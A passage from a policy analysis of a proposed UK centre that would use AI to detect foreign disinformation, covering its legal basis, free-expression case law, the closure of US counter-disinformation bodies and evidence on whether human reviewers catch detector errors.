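Behaviour is a better basis for action than opinion, but it doesn't keep lawful speech out of scope by itself, because trade unions and fan clubs also post the same message at the same time. Analysts usually choose a subject to search before they look for coordination, so content affects whose behaviour they examine. Alliance4Europe's own research also relied on content, since it had to classify the opinions in posts about the French protests of October 2026. It reports that 13.8% of English-language posts blamed migrants or Islam, compared with 2.9% of French-language posts, which is useful evidence of how the story changed abroad.

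Foreign operations also copy posts from real British voices. Alliance4Europe found that the fourth-largest source for the Pravda network's UK site was a Telegram channel carrying the name of Tommy Robinson, a British far-right activist. A rule based on behaviour would let the centre expose the Pravda site for mass-copying posts while leaving the channel alone. The rule would also need to stop the centre from treating the channel's appearance in the data as a reason to investigate its followers.

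The rule also fits poorly with a remit limited to hostile states. Alliance4Europe expects the centre to find commercial suppliers, such as firms that rent out fake accounts, before it can tell who hired them. It describes at least 29 coordinated YouTube channels that published more than 7,300 AI-made videos in ten months, with no known state behind them. The centre may act too late if it must first show that a state is involved, but if it can act on any coordinated network, it could investigate a domestic party's clumsy online campaign. A reasonable compromise would let it study an unattributed network for a short, fixed period but require evidence of a foreign link before it tried to disrupt the network.

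If the centre joined Alliance4Europe's response network, it might learn of campaigns that officials had missed. But human rights and freedom of information laws generally don't bind outside groups as they bind the state, so the centre should check a partner's list of accounts itself before passing it to a platform.

### What existing law would require

Ministers don't need an Act of Parliament to set up a unit inside a department. The government can do many things that any private person can do, such as reading public posts, publishing its findings or writing to a platform, provided no law forbids them. It can't use this freedom to compel anyone.

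The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. Two cases on police surveillance help explain how clear the legal basis for limiting these rights must be.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force also breached its duty under equality law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. By analogy, the centre would need published rules on what it searches for and whose accounts it may flag. It should also check whether its detector wrongly flags speakers of a minority language more often than others. The judgment doesn't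 suggest that the rules must be set out in statute, because good published policies might have supplied the missing limits.

In *Catt* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the privacy of John Catt, a 94-year-old peace campaigner. A police database on "domestic extremism" held records of his attendance at protests, although he had no history of violence. The court stressed that information about political opinions needs particular protection and that the police had no adequate limit on how long they kept it. The centre would face the same problem if it kept a voter's posts for years because she had once shared the hospital rumour.

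The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 may also require officials to get authorisation before they covertly follow a particular person's posts or befriend someone online under a false name. Using AI to scan a million public posts for a topic may not count as following a particular person, so officials could do it without this authorisation even though it affects far more people.

The centre's place in government will determine which other rules apply. In the Cabinet Office, it would be subject to freedom of information law, with exemptions for security matters, and usually to the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If it became part of GCHQ, like the National Cyber Security Centre, it would fall outside freedom of information law and come under a separate data protection regime for the intelligence services. RUSI leaves open whether the government should create a statutory body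 or a unit that draws on several departments' powers. If ministers choose the joint unit, they will need to establish whose powers and duties apply to each decision. Otherwise, an official could use one department's access to data while relying on another's exemption from disclosure.

A voter could ask a court to review a referral that was irrational, unfair or beyond the centre's powers. But she would first have to know about it, and the platform might not tell her.

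### What only a statute could add

Only Parliament could give the centre power to order platforms to remove posts or hand over private data. Critics might therefore prefer it to have no statute. Without one, it would have fewer formal limits but no power to compel anyone.

The best reason for a statute is that ministers couldn't change it alone. They could publish a policy today that confines the centre to foreign campaigns and requires an analyst to open every account before a referral. Courts would normally expect officials to follow that policy, but ministers could rewrite it before the next election. If the same limits were in an Act, the government would normally have to ask Parliament, in public, to change them.

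This only works if the Act is precise. The committee's proposed instruction to "combat" foreign campaigns is nearly as vague as Burnham's "disrupt", and even if it were in a statute, an analyst wouldn't know from it whether she may report a real voter's account. Parliament would need to decide which forms of disruption the centre may use and what evidence each requires.

A statute could also guarantee an outside supervisor access to the centre's files, including records of informal requests to platforms. Ministers could invite someone to inspect the files without legislation, but they could withdraw the invitation after a critical report. Finally, Parliament could give people a right to learn that the centre had referred their account, perhaps after a delay if immediate notice would help a foreign operator. They could then use existing human rights and public law remedies.

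## When does acting on a flag violate free expression?

A state violates free expression if it restricts speech without a clear basis in law, for a reason the treaties don't list, or more severely than that reason requires. Proof that a post is false, or that a foreign government wants people to read it, isn't enough to satisfy this three-part test. An agency can therefore act unlawfully on a flag even if its detector is accurate and its reviewers are careful.

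### A false report of a president's death

The closest precedent to the hospital rumour is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005). During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergey Salov, a lawyer for a rival candidate, passed around a forged issue of the parliament's newspaper. It reported that President Leonid Kuchma had died of alcohol-related heart disease and that his entourage had replaced him with a double. Salov had eight copies and, according to a Ukrainian judge, gave the newspaper to five people. The authorities convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote. He received a fine and a suspended five-year prison sentence, and lost his licence to practise law.

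The conviction passed the first two parts of the test. The criminal code was clear enough for Salov to foresee the consequences, and the conviction pursued a legitimate aim, which the Court described as giving voters true information. Article 10(2) of the European Convention does not list that aim, but it does list protecting "the rights of others", and Ukraine had linked the aim to other people's right to a fair election. A state that acts against election falsehoods should therefore usually be able to name a permitted aim.

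The European Court of Human Rights found that Salov's conviction was neither necessary nor proportionate. He hadn't written the article, and the Ukrainian courts hadn't proved that he meant to deceive anyone. Few people heard the claim from him, and the penalty was very severe. The Court added that Article 10 doesn't forbid passing on information "even if it is strongly suspected that this information might not be truthful".

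Lahmann and colleagues take the judgment to mean that a law banning disinformation merely because it is untrue would violate Article 10. This inference is reasonable, but the case concerned a man who repeated a forgery someone else had made. One judge at the European Court of Human Rights found a violation only because the penalty was so harsh.

*The Fight against Disinformation in the Council of Europe* (Krotoszynski, Koltay and Garden, 2025) explains that later cases also depend on whether the speaker acted in good faith and how many people the speech reached. The Court has protected Polish campaigners who made poorly supported accusations against local politicians in good faith, but not a newsletter editor who gave no sources. It also treats a post with few readers differently from one on a popular site. Whoever forged the hospital pictures would therefore have a weak claim under Article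 10, while a voter who shared one and asked whether it was true would have a strong one.

The UN committee that interprets Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights similarly says that states can't generally prohibit mistaken opinions or incorrect accounts of past events. A state must also show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat it cites. A general worry about trust in elections wouldn't meet that standard, but a fake notice giving voters the wrong polling day probably would.

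### Four responses to the same flag

The table applies the test to four things a government might do about the 300 accounts spreading the hospital rumour.

| Response | Does it restrict expression? | Basis in law | What could make it disproportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Indirectly, if people say less because officials are watching | Published rules on what officials may search for and keep | Keeping real voters' posts after the investigation ends |
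| Referral | Probably, if the platform acts because the state asked | A published power to refer accounts, with limits | Listing accounts that nobody has opened |
| Public attribution | Usually not, though it can harm people whom officials name | A ministry's ordinary powers are usually enough | Naming a person on weak evidence |
| Removal order | Yes | A specific power over a defined kind of unlawful content | Removing a post when a correction would have been enough |

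Monitoring is mainly a privacy problem, but it can also violate Article 10. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated Article 10 because it gave journalists' confidential material too little protection. That case concerned private messages, so an agency that reads only public posts has a stronger defence, though that defence weakens if the agency builds files on particular critics.

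Referrals are most likely to fail on their legal basis. A platform's terms of service are a private contract, so they can't authorise a state to interfere with speech. If a court decided that a voter had lost her account because of an official's email, the government would need to point to a rule that let her foresee this. An unpublished internal policy wouldn't be enough. In Europe, it is unclear whether a polite request counts as state interference at all.

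Public attribution is the easiest of the four to justify because it adds information rather than removing it. But if a ministry publishes all 300 account names as a Russian network when real voters run 180 of them, it falsely accuses those voters of working for a foreign state. The right to private life also protects their reputations.

A removal order can satisfy the test if the law behind it is narrow. France's 2018 law on the manipulation of information lets a judge order a platform to stop the spread of false claims in the three months before a national election. The law applies only if someone is spreading the claims deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. France's constitutional court upheld the law on the condition that both the falsity and the risk to the vote are obvious. The court also excluded opinions, parody and simple exaggeration. In May 2019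 a Paris court refused to use the law against a tweet in which the interior minister said that protesters had attacked a hospital. He had exaggerated a real event, and nobody had shown that the tweet spread artificially.

Courts can uphold broader bans too. In July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT's French channel because the ban had a basis in sanctions law, was temporary and responded to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A government could not easily use that reasoning against voters who repeat a rumour about a candidate's health.

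### The Leiden argument for restraint

Lahmann and colleagues argue that states should be very cautious about using AI against foreign influence campaigns. They start from the concept of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe. In a democracy, people may normally choose their own sources, including bad ones, so a state that intervenes needs a strong justification.

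They then argue that even detection affects fundamental rights. A system must process data about both foreign operators and ordinary users to learn to tell them apart. Officials will also find it hard to do nothing once software has labelled posts as part of a hostile campaign. This prediction is weaker if the analysts who receive the flags have no power to act on them.

Next comes necessity. A restriction can't be necessary unless it prevents some harm, and the researchers argue that nobody has firmly established how much harm these campaigns do. Most experts whom the EU-funded ATHENA project interviewed said that the link between campaigns and changes in behaviour was a major gap in the evidence. The article gives two examples:

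- Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio recording appeared to show the opposition politician Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud. His party lost, and many journalists treated the recording as decisive. But Russian influence efforts in the country went back years, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government.
- In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a campaign for Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate. Many Romanians were already angry with the main parties, which they saw as corrupt.

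In both examples, the campaign may have had an effect, but it is hard to separate that effect from everything else that influenced voters. It is also hard to tell whose speech is at issue, because many damaging falsehoods start domestically before foreign operators amplify them.

The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act on uncertain evidence of a danger, before scientists can measure the risk. The researchers accept that this could justify action against influence campaigns, but only if the action has a basis in law and is strictly proportionate, because precaution otherwise gives officials very wide discretion over speech. They suggest a law that would permit AI-assisted countermeasures only after a competent authority had declared a crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. At other times, they would rely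 on platforms' existing duties.

The argument for caution is convincing, but the proposed threshold is too blunt. The hospital rumour would almost certainly not count as a crisis, so a state couldn't use AI to help it send even a narrow, well-documented referral. It is also unclear whether monitoring would require a declared crisis. If it did, analysts might be unable to look for evidence of a crisis until one had been declared. Requiring more evidence of harm for more intrusive responses would better fit the principle of proportionality. Relying on platforms doesn't remove state involvement either, because the European Commission supervises how they manage risks to elections and can fine them.

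### Changed votes and crowded-out voters

Research on ordinary social media posts mostly supports the Leiden researchers' doubts. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied a panel of American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and compared their survey answers with the Russian posts in their feeds. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and one Russian organisation, so it can't rule out effects through news coverage or on other sites.

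AI has changed the quantity of propaganda more clearly than its power to persuade. Wack and others (2025), cited by Lahmann and colleagues, found that AI helped produce more misleading articles, but that these were about as persuasive as human-written ones. Conversation may work differently. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots and found that the chatbots could change their views. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to a conversation, so we can infer little from this result about rumours in a social media feed, but weak evidence about posts is no reason to dismiss a campaign that talks to voters individually.

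Supporters of intervention can reply that a campaign may damage free expression without changing any votes. The American legal scholar Tim Wu argued in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) that speech is now easy to produce and attention is scarce, so governments can silence critics by flooding the public with other material. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mainly to distract people from sensitive subjects. If bots bury a voter's question about hospital waiting times under thousands of posts, she may lose her audience even though she still formally has the right to speak.

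According to Krotoszynski and colleagues, European human rights law gives states a duty to create "a safe and enabling environment for everyone to participate in public debate". But they think this duty justifies very little interference with what people say. It is a much stronger justification for acting against a network of automated accounts than for acting against real people who repeat the network's claims.

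A government that relies on the crowding-out argument should also be able to show that fake accounts dominated a discussion or drove people out of it. The Chinese estimate measures how much the government posted, not how many genuine posts went unseen, and China's government has far more control over its platforms than a foreign campaign would. In France, none of the four foreign operations that VIGINUM found during the 2026 local elections became very visible, so they are unlikely to have drowned out many voters.

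How much a state must prove about votes depends on which aim it chooses. If it aims to protect the candidate's reputation, it can cite the harm a false claim of serious illness does her, even if nobody votes differently. Krotoszynski and colleagues observe that in election cases the European Court has consistently focused on candidates' reputations. A government therefore has firmer ground for acting on a specific false claim about a named person than for protecting "public debate" in general.

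### When the claim is about the government

Salov told the European Court that there had also been false stories about other candidates, but that the authorities had punished people only for those about the president. The Court didn't rule on this complaint. Indian judges have since dealt with the problem directly.

In April 2023 the Indian government amended its rules for online platforms to require them to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its protection from liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association challenged the rule.

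In January 2024, the two judges who first heard the case split, with Justice Gautam Patel wanting to strike the rule down and Justice Neela Gokhale wanting to uphold it. According to Gupta's summary in *Judgment Matrix* (2024), Gokhale considered the rule a permissible way to prevent misinformation. She thought the challenge was premature because it relied on fears of misuse, and that a platform could add a disclaimer instead of removing content. That September a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel, and the Bombay High Court recorded the final result in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024).

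Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* sets out Chandurkar's reasoning. The government would have been "the arbiter in its own cause", since its own unit would have decided which claims about it were true. The rule didn't define "fake", "false" or "misleading", so platforms would have removed lawful posts to be safe. He also held that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't include a right to the truth that the state can enforce by restricting speech. The government argued that anyone could challenge the unit's findings in court, but Chandurkar didn't consider this an adequate safeguard.

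Critics have called Britain's planned centre, the abandoned US board and the Indian unit a "Ministry of Truth". The label fits the Indian unit best because its staff would have judged claims about their own government, and platforms would have had a strong financial reason to obey. Verfassungsblog (2024) uses the phrase for this reason.

The judgment may be overturned on appeal. In March 2026 India's Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the ruling, according to Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*. The chief justice said that online misinformation could be dangerous but that any system for regulating it would need clearly defined safeguards, as the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports. In August the Supreme Court of India (2026) also paused several related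 High Court cases, including one by X and a new one by Kamra. The government had asked for the pause because those cases relied heavily on the Bombay ruling, according to thetechtrace's *Edition 34*.

The same conflict of interest could arise in an agency that looks only for foreign campaigns. If the candidate in the hospital rumour were the sitting prime minister, VIGINUM's analysts would be assessing a claim about the head of the government they work for. They could still report fake accounts, because that doesn't require them to judge her health. Someone independent of the government should decide whether the claim is false.

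### Persuading and coercing platforms

US law has the most developed rules on when a referral becomes censorship. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to stop carrying it, but they may not coerce the company.

The Supreme Court found a violation of free expression in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for people under 18. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court found that it had set out to suppress publications and had succeeded. Adults couldn't buy the listed books from those distributors either, though many of the books were lawful.

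In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to go easy on an insurer's legal breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, would be unconstitutional. Judges in such cases consider the official's wording and tone, any regulatory power over the company, any mention of adverse consequences, and whether the company felt threatened. In July 2025 an appeals court nevertheless found Vullo immune from the claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted in 2018.

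Suppose an agency emails a platform a list of 300 flagged accounts and asks it to check them against its own rules. This is probably persuasion. If the email adds that the minister will remember the platform's answer when the government reviews the platform's tax treatment, it is probably coercion, even if an analyst has checked every account.

An official's formal powers can also make an informal request more threatening. The power to order removals, which Britain's Electoral Commission asked for, would change how platforms read its ordinary emails. A law that gives a regulator this power should therefore require the regulator to say whether each message is a request or an order.

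In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court left open how these rules apply to social media. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. A district judge issued a broad injunction, which an appeals court narrowed. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue for the order they wanted. They had to show that officials had probably caused the platforms to restrict their posts and would probably do so again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and most plaintiffs couldn't trace a particular restriction to a particular official. Jill Hines, an anti-vaccine activist, had the strongest case, but she could barely link past restrictions to officials and couldn't show a substantial risk of future harm.

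The majority didn't decide whether any official had broken the law. The three dissenters thought officials had, and the Louisiana Attorney General quotes the passage in which they say so.

The Trump administration inherited the case in 2025 and settled it in March 2026 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) shows that the decree is much narrower than the protection for all Americans described in the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. The decree binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and it covers only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms. Officials may not threaten those platforms with punishment or dictate their moderation decisions, but they may still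 tell a platform that a post is false or harmful.

The decree also states that it is not evidence or an admission that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so DiResta is right that it does not prove a "censorship regime". She goes too far in saying that it lets the agencies keep doing what they actually did, because the Supreme Court never decided whether they had coerced anyone. She also has a stake in the dispute, since she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the research groups the plaintiffs criticised.

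### The closure of the US bodies

By the time of the settlement, the US government had closed most of its bodies for countering disinformation. The Department of Homeland Security paused its Disinformation Governance Board three weeks after announcing it in 2022 and abolished it that August. The board had no power to remove posts, but the department had struggled to explain what the board would do.

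The State Department's Global Engagement Center was responsible for countering foreign propaganda abroad, but Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued over the center's support for companies that also rated American media. NewsGuard, one of these companies, said that none of the department's money had paid for those ratings. The plaintiffs replied that the center had still promoted the company. Congress ended the center's funding in late 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025.

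No court ruled on whether the centre was responsible for the ratings, because the department settled in April 2026. According to DiResta, the department agreed that until the end of January 2036 it would not fund or promote tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. It may still develop tools for its own use against foreign threats.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship". The order prohibits federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech and directs the attorney general to investigate the previous administration. The prohibition added little to the law, since the Constitution already forbids such restrictions, but it signalled that contact with platforms had become risky for officials. On 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which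 had investigated covert foreign campaigns since 2017. In her memo, she cited more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse.

In December 2025 the administration extended the censorship charge to people outside the US government. The State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing American views:

- Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who helped to bring about the Digital Services Act;
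- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate;
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index;
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

Breton once had regulatory power over platforms, so accusing him of coercion at least raises a real legal question. The other four ran private organisations that could criticise platforms and report posts but couldn't punish a company that refused to act. Under the standard in *Vullo*, their conduct looks much more like persuasion than coercion. The bans also penalise people for their advocacy. Ahmed lived legally in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped officials from detaining him.

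These closures and bans don't establish whether any of the censorship complaints against the US bodies were justified. Complete, published records of what officials had asked platforms to do would have made the accusations easier to test. The new administration might still have closed the bodies, because it had political reasons to do so whatever the records showed.

### What a reviewer's signature can add

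Human review can't make an unlawful restriction lawful. People made every important decision in these cases. Prosecutors and judges examined Salov's conduct at several levels, commissioners in Rhode Island drew up the lists of books, and India planned to staff its fact-check unit with officials. If an agency has no power to order a removal, an analyst's approval doesn't give it that power. A reviewer also can't add an aim that the treaties don't list, or remove a conflict of interest by being conscientious.

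A reviewer can help assess necessity and proportionality, because these depend on facts that a suspicion score may leave out. *Salov* suggests that the reviewer should ask whether the person invented the claim or repeated it, whether there is evidence that they meant to deceive, how many people saw the post, and whether a correction or a label would deal with the harm.

The reviewer also needs to write down the reasons for each decision. In March 2000, the Ukrainian judge in Salov's case found that investigators had not shown a crime and sent the case back. Four months later, the same judge convicted him on the same evidence without properly explaining the change. The European Court of Human Rights gave this as one reason the trial was unfair. If an analyst clears a voter's account and later refers it, the file should show what new evidence changed the decision.

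## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch many of the software's mistakes, but disinformation campaign posts are so rare that the mistakes reviewers miss can outnumber the campaign posts they find. Suppose a detector scans a million posts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, belong to a campaign. It catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 950 posts and wrongly flag 9,990, so only 8.7% of its flags would be right, even though its error rates would make it sound accurate.

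At one minute per post, one analyst would need about 182 hours to check all the flagged posts. In the hospital case, that is nearly all the working time left before the vote. If reviewers recognised all 950 campaign posts and accepted only a fifth of the false positives, they would still confirm the software's flags on 1,998 innocent posts. The table compares this result with those for a rarer campaign and a better detector.

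| | Campaign is 0.1% of posts | Campaign is 0.01% of posts | Campaign is 0.1%, but the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,940 | 10,094 | 1,949 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 0.9% | 48.7% |
| Review time | 182 hours | 168 hours | 32 hours |
| Innocent posts that reviewers approve | 1,998 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of approved posts that are innocent | 68% | 95% | 17% |

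When the campaign is ten times rarer, reviewers still have almost as much work, because nearly all the flags come from ordinary posts. Improving the detector helps more than improving the reviewers. Having reviewers reject 80% of false positives removes as many of them as cutting the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%, but the reviewers need weeks to do it.

An agency could easily miss this problem if it tested the detector on equal numbers of campaign and ordinary posts, because 99% of the flags in that test would be right.

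The calculation treats each post separately. Analysts often judge whole networks instead, which saves time but means that one wrong decision can affect hundreds of people.

### Automation bias among doctors and officials

The assumption that reviewers accept a fifth of false positives is roughly in line with a medical experiment. Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose knee ligament injuries on 200 MRI scans, once with AI advice and once without. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician diagnosed correctly without it, the clinician's answer with the AI's advice was wrong about a quarter of the time.

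Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this study as an example of how the AI Act's provision on automation bias fails, because automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with AI advice. The study took place in China before the Act existed. The figure is accurate but misleading by itself. The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, leading them to correct 833 diagnoses and to change 132 correct ones to wrong ones. Automation bias accounts for a large share of the remaining mistakes partly because the AI prevented many others.

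In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. An agency therefore can't find out by asking its analysts whether they defer to the software.

Wrong advice can do much more damage once people have learned to trust its source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the product and chose its error rate, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in hospitals.

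These findings apply only partly to disinformation. A scan contains much of the evidence a doctor needs, and surgery may later reveal the right answer, but an analyst may never learn who ran an account. Another difference is that the knee software was right about nine times in ten, while only one in ten of the hypothetical detector's flags is correct. Analysts who see so many false flags might stop trusting the software and dismiss real campaign posts.

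Research on public officials gives less reason to worry about automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This comparison doesn't show how well they rejected bad advice from either source.

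In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families had made them more careful. In a separate experiment, 124 police officers also appeared to favour advice that confirmed what they already thought. An analyst might accept a flag too readily if the account's owner belongs to a minority that the analyst associates with a hostile state.

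Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' data protection authority, describes a study by the European Commission's research service of 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a government's analysts behaved the same way, they might be slow to reject the software's flags on the government's critics.

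Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to it than the general public. But the academy selects its students, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training. Better models don't remove the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong.

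### Does adding a person improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by a fairly large margin (0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by a small margin (0.23 standard deviations).

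The results depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a combination that beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from the same research team illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
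| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. But people were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task closer to disinformation work. A reviewer who only rereads a flagged post and asks whether it sounds fake may therefore add nothing. She is more likely to help if she checks information the software didn't have, such as whether the account's owner has posted about local football for ten years.

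In more than 95% of the systems examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most flag review works. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. These showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

All the experiments predate July 2023, so none tested current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the loss relative to the better of the person or the software alone disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The average is therefore weak evidence that a person would make a modern detector worse, but better evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve it.

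Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, a popular remedy, nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a randomised study of hospital clinicians in which explanations of an AI model's output did not meaningfully offset its bias. The EDPS describes another experiment, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

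The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, although it lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a false assumption. Explanations are worth keeping even if they don't help reviewers, because a voter who loses her account needs one to contest the decision.

### Review as an excuse for bad software

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can make matters worse. Governments know that algorithms make harmful mistakes, so they let agencies use them on condition that a person supervises them. This protects the public only if people can supervise the algorithms effectively, and Green thinks the evidence shows that they usually can't. The rule then reassures people while the faulty system stays in use, and the agency can blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

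He would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their plan for overseeing it works. The public could then review the evidence and reject the system.

Green is right that reviewers shouldn't count as a safeguard until someone has tested whether they catch mistakes. But his argument isn't a reason to remove reviewers from a system already in use. In the hypothetical case, even mediocre reviewers save about 8,000 innocent posts. The danger is that an agency will use the reviewers to justify a detector that wrongly flags 9,990 posts.

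Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. In robotics, they explain, the loop consists of sensors sending information to a person, who sends instructions back to the machine. A decision system has no such loop, so the phrase doesn't reveal what the person sees, when she can step in or whether stepping in makes any difference. They advise readers to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it.

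This is a useful test, although the paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure any system. It also misreads Vaccaro and colleagues when it suggests that better models may lead to worse outcomes. A person may make a strong model less accurate, but the two together can still be more accurate than a person with a weaker model.

The EDPS gives examples of reviewers who had little chance to do their job:

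- In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated welfare debt notices. Many issued them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.
- In Poland, job centre advisers could change the category that an algorithm gave an unemployed person. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.
- In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

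The Spanish figure is the hardest to interpret, because if the software is right 95% of the time, a careful officer should agree with it about that often. An agency should therefore compare how often the software is right with how often its reviewers agree with it. In the hypothetical case, good reviewers would reject 91% of flags, so 95% agreement would mean that almost nobody was checking.

### What a person can add

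The best argument for human review is that people can look for evidence outside the post. A reviewer would need to do this to recognise the voter's hospital picture as a joke. Language models can do some of this too if the agency gives them access to the evidence. But collecting every flagged user's history for them would require much more surveillance than having a person look into the doubtful cases.

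Accountability is a separate reason to require human review. Having a named official answer for a decision is valuable even if she is no more accurate than the software, provided she used her own judgment.

It can also be unfair to her. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. If a manager gives an analyst 10,940 flags and a week to check them, and she wrongly approves the voter's account, the manager is mostly at fault.

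### Designs that make review more effective

Several designs could help reviewers think for themselves, though most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and airport security. The EDPS doesn't give figures for how much these designs would help people who review online posts.

Reviewers could make a decision before they see the software's verdict. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Managers can then count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Hiding the verdict is harder when reviewers see only flagged posts, because they know the software has flagged everything in their queue. The agency would have to mix in some unflagged posts, which would also help it estimate how many campaign posts the detector misses.

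A blind second review could remove many more false positives. If two reviewers each accept a fifth of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%, or about 400 posts instead of 1,998. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because the same misleading joke may fool both. Requiring two approvals will also let more real campaign posts through.

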